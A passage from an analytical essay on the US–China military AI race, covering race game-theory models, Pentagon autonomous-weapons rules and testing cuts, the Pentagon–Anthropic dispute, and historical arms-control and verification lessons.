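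A few writers disagreed. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" and set back the PLA's modernization. They argued against haste on military grounds, without appealing to ethics or arms control.

The Lancaster study probably overstates how widespread the enthusiasm was. The researchers selected articles whose titles contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military", and an officer who thought AI was a distraction would seldom write such an article. The articles are also public and don't state official policy, and more than a third never mentioned the United States. The sample ends in 2022, before DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K3 and the 2025 parade, so Chinese writers may be less impressed by American AI today.

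Still, the sample matches Bresnick's, in which most authors also thought the United States was ahead. The two samples cover some of the same years and may share articles, so they are not fully independent. But neither supports the idea that Chinese officers were confident of winning during those years.

### Is Beijing after general AI or wide use?

China's public documents mostly suggest that its priority is wide use of AI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed national plan for AI, aims to spread the technology through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an aging population. It never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for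 a serious state project to build general AI.

The five-year plan published in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the goal may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build general intelligence. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that true general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world. An effort to build better robots would differ from the American race to train ever larger language models, but it could eventually matter a good deal to an army.

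On the other side, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build general AI, though they have had much less money to do it with. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A government can also change its mind, or secretly run a program that contradicts its public statements, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. On the public record, though, the case for wide use is stronger.

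Americans could still have reason to worry. A China that is good at putting AI to use would be a weaker rival in a race to superintelligence but a stronger one in drones, targeting and planning, where adoption matters more than having the best model. People who cite China's interest in wide use as a reason for the United States to relax are answering Aschenbrenner but not Scharre, who thinks the contest is about adoption.

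The Trump administration has described winning in similar terms. David Sacks said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction". By that definition, the two governments are competing for customers at least as much as for a breakthrough.

### Each side cites the other

The history of China's 2017 plan shows how the argument can reinforce itself. In late 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. Chinese articles on military AI, which had been rare, became more common over the next two years. When the White House published two reports on AI in 2016, many of the same strategists took them as a sign that AI was becoming an American national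 strategy.

China's plan followed in July 2017. Some foreign analysts found that it resembled the American documents in both its broad goals and its detailed recommendations.

The Chinese plan then alarmed Americans. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the military contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". By 2021 Schmidt's commission was citing "China's plans" as a reason to spend five times as much. If the analysts were right about the resemblance, American officials were partly alarmed by a version of their own ideas.

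The claim that China's plan alarmed Americans is well supported, because the commission named China's plans. The claim that American actions prompted the Chinese plan is less certain. The Lancaster study infers it from timing, similar wording and what military writers said, and acknowledges that some Chinese AI programs date from before 2016. AlphaGo, a company's research project about a board game, also shocked China, and American restraint in weapons would not have prevented that.

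In December 2026, Mike Rounds, the senator who had opposed the six-month pause, told a defense conference in California that China had created "their own version" of the Joint Fires Network. The network is an American system that links sensors and weapons so that forces can find and hit targets faster. Rounds said that over the past year China had built AI into its version faster "than we could have imagined", according to *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026).

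If Rounds is right, Chinese engineers imitated an American program, and their imitation is now a reason for Americans to move faster. Rounds gave no figures, and outsiders can't check how well the Chinese network works. On the same panel, Horacio Rozanski, the head of Booz Allen, warned that advanced Nvidia chips could go into Chinese weapons. His company helped sound the alarm in 2017, and it sells AI to the US government.

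The loop can also change who wins arguments inside each country. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but the same thing happens in reverse when a Chinese military parade embarrasses an American senator who has called for caution.

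### What would happen without a rival

Much of this work would go on even if China stopped. The war in Ukraine has persuaded armies around the world that they need drones, and American forces have also faced drones in the Middle East. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in May, a speaker praised the US Army in Europe for planning a defensive line that relies on largely uncrewed systems as a tripwire, a concept based on lessons from Ukraine. The rival there is Russia, so an American agreement with Beijing would not remove the reason for the line.

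Other projects would make sense even without a foreign rival. The Pentagon, with three million employees, would still want to know whether AI could do some of its paperwork. China would still have reason to automate factories because its workforce is aging, and the PLA would still want decision support to make up for the weaknesses it sees in its officers.

The rivalry probably affects the size and speed of these programs more than whether they exist. The war in Ukraine explains why the Pentagon wants cheap drones, but a possible war across the Pacific better explains why it wants so many so soon. Export controls on chips are an exception, because without China the United States would have had little reason to impose them.

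## What racing does to safety

Officials who want a weapon sooner have to save time somewhere, and testing is one of the easiest steps to cut. A country that skips tests may gain an edge over its rival. But if the weapon goes wrong badly enough, for example by starting a war nobody wanted, the rival suffers too.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states are competing to field a new AI weapon, and each can either be careful or rush. Winning is worth +10 and losing −10. An accident is worth −40 to each state, whoever was ahead. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 90 percent of the time. Each state that rushes adds *p* to the probability of an accident.

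Take *p* = 0.1. A state that rushes against a careful rival has a 90 percent chance of avoiding an accident, and in that case it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Its overall payoff is therefore 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40 = 3.2, and the careful rival's is 0.9 × (−8) − 0.1 × 40 = −11.2. If both rush, the chance of an accident is 20 percent and neither has an edge, so each can expect −8. In the table, state A's payoff comes first:

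| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0, 0 | −11.2, 3.2 |
| **A rushes** | 3.2, −11.2 | −8, −8 |

Whatever B does, A does better by rushing. B reasons the same way, so both rush and end up with −8 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither government is aggressive or stupid.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the whole AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security. But that formula has no term for accidents, on the reasoning that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and harm from badly controlled AI a more distant one. Leaving accidents out makes haste look better than it is. In the two-state game, rushing improves a state's prospects by 8 if nothing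 goes wrong and costs it 40 if something does, so it pays only when

**8(1 − *p*) > 40*p***, or ***p* < 1/6**

If *p* is above 1/6, care is the better choice whether or not the rival rushes, so both states will be careful without a treaty.

The most dangerous weapon in this game is one just safe enough that both states rush it. At *p* = 0.2 neither state rushes, and there is no chance of an accident. At *p* = 0.15 both rush, and the chance of an accident is 30 percent. Making the weapon a little safer could therefore make an accident much more likely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes a similar result from a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which investing in safety can raise the risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

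The threshold also depends on leaders' beliefs. If they think winning and losing matter twice as much, at +20 and −20, rushing is worthwhile until *p* reaches about 29 percent. At *p* = 0.25, both would then rush despite an even chance of disaster. If they think haste would raise their chance of winning only from 50 to 60 percent, rushing stops being worthwhile at just under 5 percent. Leaders who accept the "two years behind" argument believe both that losing would be terrible and that speed decides who loses. The argument can therefore make a race more dangerous even if it is wrong about the weapons.

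All these payoffs are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *p*. It must differ greatly between a drone that mistakes a truck for a tank and an AI system that escapes human control. Experts disagree widely about loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. It also quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

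### Racing to the Precipice

Governments can choose how many safety precautions to take, and they are rarely equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both facts in its model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI.

Each team has an ability somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, teams tend to be far apart in ability, and cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

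Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead in ability by Δ. The follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. That gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

***s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s***, or ***s* ≤ Δ/*e***

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.25 accepts a 75 percent chance of disaster, and one ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

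The model's best-known result concerns what the teams know about each other. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

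The race is always safest when neither team knows either team's ability. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks when that ability is low, and as *µ* grows it becomes unlikely that both teams are weak. When both teams know both abilities, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But knowing both abilities is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With low enmity and *µ* = 1, it reduces the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent.

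More competitors usually increase the chance of disaster. With *µ* = 2, full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 percent. That matters if the real race includes several companies as well as two governments.

The model doesn't show that Washington and Beijing should hide their progress from each other. In its safest case, teams don't know even their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that position, but a government with a working drone is not. The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does next.

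### When openness helps

Later models changed some of these assumptions, and the case for secrecy got weaker. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If each state's performance *k* is its ability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

**e^(*mkᵢ*) / (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*))**

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10.

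When states learn about each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races. Sharing information is therefore most dangerous in the kind of race Aschenbrenner expects, where a small lead decides the outcome. If armed forces take years to integrate AI and a small lead often brings no advantage, sharing information should usually reduce the risk.

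They also found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. Each state's precautions protect both states, so each is tempted to rely on the other's. Military AI fits this description better than it fits a race for a single invention, because China and the United States will both field weapons whichever is ahead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep watching and responding to each other. Each can pause, race at full speed or do anything in between. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

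In the game between companies, low risk leads to racing and high risk leads to restraint, as in the two-state game. At intermediate risk, two companies will race if each expects the other to race, but they might hold back if each expects restraint.

Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race, while safety research moves at half speed. If both slow down to match the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. They are better off slowing down together if racing carries more than a 5 percent chance each year of losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses, so the break-even risk would be lower for anyone who also cared about the public's losses.

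Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so cheating is more attractive. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models deal with different information. A government may panic when it learns how strong its rival is, but it has less reason to if it can see whether that rival is keeping to a slower pace.

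### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

These models show how a race could wear down safety, but determining whether it has requires looking at the record. The main American safeguard is the senior-level review of autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security. The 2023 version was still in force in late July.

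The push for speed has put the directive under review, but that doesn't show that anyone has weakened it. The review may well end in looser rules, but the order for it doesn't require that, and the directive has gaps worth closing. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, and clarifying this would make the rule safer.

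The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The officials who apply the directive therefore have a lot of discretion. According to Just Security, there were no known reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon hasn't directly denied having one.

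Congress has been moving toward stricter rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that people be able to supervise these systems, stop them and take manual control, and that the systems record how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to log failures and near misses, and would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

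Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced most of this language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. In the same committee draft, which is not law, the senators also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. Some senators who want more military AI evidently don't think safeguards will make the US lose the race.

### Cuts to weapons testing

The draft would also give new work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons perform in realistic conditions. The office would have to make sure AI systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their tactics to defeat those systems. Yet the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Pentagon wants its total budget to grow by about half, so the office's share would fall to less than a quarter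 of what it was. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut about half its staff.

The armed services do much of the testing themselves, so this doesn't mean two-thirds less testing. But a service that has spent years on a weapon wants it to pass, as the Army did with its Apache and Shadow teams. An outside office is useful because it has no stake in the result.

The evidence shows only that these cuts came while officials were saying that speed wins, not that the race with China caused them. The office tests ships, missiles and aircraft as well as AI, and an official worried mainly about Chinese AI would have had little reason to cut all of it. A general dislike of oversight explains the cuts at least as well. A memo justifying them by China's pace would be much better evidence that the race was the cause, and so would proof that AI testing had lost more than other kinds.

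### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over limits on how Claude could be used, not over testing. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use," and Anthropic lost its federal business because it kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The government has a good argument that an AI company should not be able to veto a lawful operation, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. But requiring an operation to be lawful rules out little here. The directive allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, and its standard for human judgment is vague. A company that thought its model was too unreliable to choose targets could not count on the law to prevent that use.

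The dispute is better evidence that talk of a race affects safety than the testing cuts are, because the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" in its January strategy, which calls military AI a race. But the race can't be the whole explanation. The Trump administration also wanted to establish who sets the terms. Claude was valuable and had reportedly made Maven much faster. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous offensive weapons would have changed little in the short run, because the American armed forces apparently weren't using them anyway. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would probably have kept the model and accepted the limits.

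The effect on other companies could be larger than the effect on Anthropic. The Pentagon's other suppliers, including xAI, have now seen that a company can lose its government business over a safety limit. They face the same problem as the states in the two-state game, because a careful supplier loses the contract to a less careful one, and everyone shares the harm if the less careful one's model fails. The order against Anthropic doesn't show whether any competitor has actually dropped a limit because of the dispute.

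The Senate draft wouldn't restore Anthropic's limits. It regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

### The race as an argument against regulation

The link between the race and weaker rules is easier to document for civilian AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. The paper includes many examples from American politics.

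In 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could harm national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Even Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". About a year later, the Pentagon treated Anthropic's own limits as such a barrier.

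Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is the clearest case of the race argument contributing to a cut in safety rules, because the White House gave American leadership as a reason. But Trump also revoked many of Biden's other orders, and might have revoked this one even without a Chinese rival. The revocation left Directive 3000.09 in place, so it is weak evidence about how the Pentagon tests weapons.

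Appeals to national security do not always defeat AI regulation, though Abiri calls them a "nearly irresistible argument" against it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Congress never enacted the ban.

Abiri then asks whether the sacrifice would work even if the race is real. He identifies three assumptions that must all be true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

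Abiri points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a popular voting leaderboard fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Percentages like these are poor measures of a lead, but he is right that rivals can catch up with any given model within months. He goes too far in suggesting that leads don't last. American labs have repeatedly renewed theirs since 2023, and a lead of a few months could still be useful if it never disappears.

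He argues that rules would do little to slow development, partly by analogy with environmental standards, which he says created Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. But those standards helped create customers for electric cars, and a rule about how targeting software is tested would not create any. A stronger argument for his view is that a testing rule adds only a fixed delay.

Abiri's third objection is the most important one for weapons. A country can become less safe by reaching a capability first if its own systems fail or its rival copies them before anyone has found the flaws. But he overstates this too when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" that people will deploy AI they can't control. Companies might learn to control such AI in time, or never build it. Hardly anyone would openly defend the full form of the belief he attacks, that gaining a month is worth any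 loss of safety, though Hegseth's preference for speed over "imperfect alignment" comes close.

### What is known about China's rules

China has also relaxed some of its plans for civilian AI. In July 2023 its regulators issued rules for generative AI that dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri sees the same reasoning behind this as in Washington, though he acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial because Chinese officials debate in private. A wish to help Chinese companies make money would explain the change just as well.

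Those rules apply only to products for the public, so they aren't evidence of what the PLA does. The best evidence on military testing is still the Chinese articles that Bresnick reviewed. They describe the lack of testing standards as a problem, but it could have come from inexperience rather than haste. China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo in April 2025 to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", but his speech doesn't show how the PLA tests its weapons in practice. There is no good public evidence on whether fear of the United States has led the PLA to cut its testing.

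American officials can easily fill this gap by assuming that the PLA skips its tests, which makes American tests look like a one-sided handicap. But in the two-state game, a rival's carelessness is not a reason to be careless too. Whatever its rival does, a state does better by rushing at *p* = 0.1 and by being careful at *p* = 0.2. A careless PLA would raise the chance of an accident that harms Americans as well, so the United States has a selfish reason to want China's weapons tested properly.

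### Why armed forces test anyway

Armed forces have strong reasons of their own to want weapons that work. After the Switchblade's failures in Ukraine, soldiers and sailors know that an unreliable weapon can get them killed.

Developers sometimes give a weapon less autonomy than it could have. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves and attack in groups, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that a person must still decide whether each drone attacks. Developers often limit autonomy for technical reasons, including the risk that an enemy could hack the weapon or that it could attack the wrong target.

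The two-state game leaves this out, because it assumes that a rushed weapon works unless it causes a disaster. Suppose instead that a rushed weapon fails a fraction *f* of the time, and that a state whose weapon fails has only a 10 percent chance of beating a careful rival. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.9 − 0.8*f*. With *p* at 0.1, rushing is no longer the better choice once *f* is above about 22 percent. A government that expected a higher failure rate than that would test its weapons even if it cared nothing about accidents that harm others.

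This self-interest works best for failures that are common and easy to see. A fault that appears once in 1,000 flights has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 100. Missing it hardly matters if the result is one lost drone, but it matters a great deal if the fault makes the drone attack a neutral ship. Self-interest is also weaker when the failure harms other people, such as civilians near a battlefield, or when the officer who meets a fielding deadline has moved to another job before the weapon fails.

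Military self-interest should therefore keep testing from collapsing completely, since commanders want weapons that work. It protects less against rare accidents and harm to outsiders, which are the risks the race models cover.

### Using a lead to buy safety

Some supporters of speed say they want a big lead so that they can be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument. In it, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead, so increasing the lead from 0.25 to 0.75 cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 25 percent at full enmity.

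*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a way to estimate what the extra time would be worth. It includes a formula in which safety improves with time, but more and more slowly:

**chance that a system is safe = 1 − e^(−*λt*)**

Here *t* is the time spent on safety and *λ* is how fast researchers learn. If *λ* is 0.1 per month, a system has a 70 percent chance of being safe after 12 months. A country that used a seven-month lead to keep working on safety would raise that chance to 85 percent, halving the remaining risk. Nobody has measured *λ*, and if researchers learned only a tenth as fast, the same seven months would cut the remaining risk by 7 percent.

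A lead can also change what the follower does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology before catching up. A follower that is both hostile and fairly close may gamble on an unsafe system, because skimping on safety is its only chance of winning. China is close behind in frontier models and has little trust in Washington, so a slightly longer American lead might not make it any more cautious. That would probably take a much longer lead, which would be hard to get.

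The leader also has to use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wanted, but a government that fears its rival may never feel far enough ahead to do that.

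## What the race does to arms control

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rivals build, test or use. In the two-state game, both governments would be better off with one, but they first have to settle its terms, and claims about who is ahead make that harder.

### Why a lead makes bargaining hard

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limits even when one was ahead of the other. Whenever someone proposes a freeze, the leader objects to giving up its lead and the follower objects to being stuck behind, but a small bargaining model helps explain when they can still agree.

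Suppose each state values getting its way in a future crisis at 100, and the leader would have a 60 percent chance of getting its way if both stopped building today. Continuing to race would reduce each state's payoff by 5. A state accepts a freeze only if the freeze is worth at least as much to it as racing. The value of racing is 100 times the chance the state expects to have of getting its way if the race continues, minus 5.

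| Leader's forecast of its own chances | Follower's forecast of its own chances | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 55 | 35 | Yes, on a freeze at today's levels |
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 45 | Yes, but on more equal terms than today's |
| 70% | 50% | 65 | 45 | No, because together they want 110 |

In the second row, the follower expects to catch up, so it won't agree to a freeze at 40. The leader also expects the follower to catch up, so it prefers an even split now to paying for a race that ends in the same split. In the third row, the leader expects to pull away, while the follower expects to catch up. They can't both be right, but no division of the 100 satisfies both.

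If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two forecasts, *c* is the cost of racing and *V* is the value of winning, a deal is possible only when

***p*₁ + *p*₂ ≤ 1 + 2*c*/*V***

James Fearon used similar reasoning in 1995 to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. A lead alone doesn't rule out a deal, but a deal is harder to reach when each government expects to gain from more time.

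*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI "escapes easy counting", which gives both governments room for that kind of optimism. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could reply that Kimi K3 came within months of the best American models anyway.

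Each side also has to worry about cheating. A rival that secretly carried on at full pace would gain three months if inspectors caught it after three months, and it would have to hide for two years to gain two years. Verification therefore only has to catch a violation before the gain becomes dangerous. If AI research began to accelerate itself, though, even a three-month delay in detection might be too long.

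The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly because the United States was ahead. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its atomic bombs once an international body controlled the technology everywhere. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. They contrast the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

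### Battleships in 1922

Rivals have agreed to limit their weapons even when their forces were unequal. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, 15 of them still under construction. Britain had the largest navy, but the United States was building fast enough to overtake it.

Three months later, five countries signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States got 525,000 tons each and Japan got 315,000. Britain gave up its lead, and the United States accepted parity even though it was about to take the lead. Neither wanted to pay for more ships. Britain was deep in debt from the First World War, and Congress had little interest in a larger fleet.

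Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total and settled for 60. It could not outbuild American shipyards, so a race would probably have left it further behind. Japan also won a promise that Britain and the United States would not build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. American code-breakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables during the talks, which helped Hughes hold out for the lower figure.

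The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. A ship's weight is harder to judge from a distance, and some Japanese cruisers later exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons. Navies also shifted much of their competition to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each one but not how many a country could have. By 1934 Japan's leaders would no longer accept 60 percent. They gave notice of withdrawal that December, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

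### Missiles in 1972

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One limited each country to 200 interceptors against ballistic missiles. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land to America's 1,054 and allowed it more on submarines too.

The United States accepted the lower numbers because it was ahead in other ways. It had more long-range bombers, which the deal didn't count, and had begun to put several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target. The two forces were roughly equal only if one country's advantages made up for the other's. Senator Henry Jackson disliked the arrangement and persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

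Leaving multiple warheads unlimited preserved the American lead in them for only a few years. Neither side had made an offer to limit them that the other would accept. The Soviets tested their own in 1973, then put them on larger missiles that could carry more of them than the American ones. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, said he wished he had thought harder about what a world full of such missiles would be like.

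The negotiators counted launchers because a satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the agreement on missile defenses, and Moscow later admitted the violation.

The biological weapons convention also dates from 1972, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly and grossly violated it for years. One pair of agreements proves little, but the same government broadly kept to the limits that its rival could check.

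*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the United States first tried to lock in its nuclear advantage, then turned to arms control after most of that advantage was gone. The naval treaty suggests that parity isn't strictly necessary, since Japan accepted an inferior position for over a decade. But the treaty broke down over that inferiority.

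The United States and China could conceivably balance different advantages, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, with America ahead in models and chips and China ahead in making small drones. But an agreement would still have to limit something that can be counted.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers are trying to work out a model's behavior from its internal structure, but the methods aren't mature enough to convince experts in general, let alone a suspicious government.

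The restriction that makes a drone ask a person before each attack may be a few lines of code. An army could show inspectors the restricted software, then load a version without the restriction after they left, with no change to the drone's body, camera or chip. It could then copy that version to 10,000 drones at almost no cost. Even inspectors who had all the code could not predict how the drone would behave in every situation.

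The army would also have good reason to withhold its code, because a rival who studies targeting software may learn how to fool it. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) identifies this worry as an obstacle to agreement. There is a Cold War parallel in American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. Jeffrey Ding's study of those efforts, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex kinds took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

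### What inspectors could check instead

An agreement could regulate conduct rather than software. The US Senate's draft defense bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they selected their targets. If China had a similar rule, a government accused of letting a drone swarm attack a neutral ship could release the records. It could also give the other side a digital fingerprint of each day's records in advance. This is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The other side could then check that nobody had edited the records afterward, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

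Observers at military exercises could test human control directly by asking the host to cut the radio link between its drones and their operators, then watching whether the drones return home or go on choosing targets. The host might load more restrictive software for the day, so one exercise would prove little. Many exercises over several years would be more informative, because an army that always practices with human approval gets little practice in fighting without it. Rivals have agreed to observe each other's exercises before. In 1986, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give notice of exercises in Europe involving 13,000 or more troops and to invite observers to the larger ones.

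A command procedure, such as a rule that two officers must approve every launch, affects staffing, training and the layout of the command post. Secretly dropping it would require many people to keep quiet, and one of them might tell a foreign government. That can take a long time, however, as it took well over a decade for a defector to reveal the size of the Soviet biological weapons program.

Chips are the part of AI that an arms control agreement could most easily monitor. Some of the proposals Hatz reviews would control them as nuclear agreements control uranium and plutonium, since they are a physical ingredient that few countries can make. Big data centers are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips inside. This might work for a limit on training frontier models, but it would do little about small drones, which use much simpler hardware.

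A cap on chips would also have the same problem as the Baruch Plan. If Colin Kahl's estimate is right, freezing computing power at today's levels would lock in a five-to-one American advantage. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that without a large concession in return. Equal caps would require the United States to stop using most of its chips or let China build many more.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

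In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that this was the first such agreement between the two countries, and that it came after China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months. American and Chinese experts had already discussed the idea in unofficial talks run by Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing (Brookings, 2025). The experts had also worked on a shared glossary, because they kept using the same AI terms to mean different things.

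The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A computer could still filter the warnings that reach a president or recommend which targets to hit. The statement also includes no means of verification, and neither government gave up much by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

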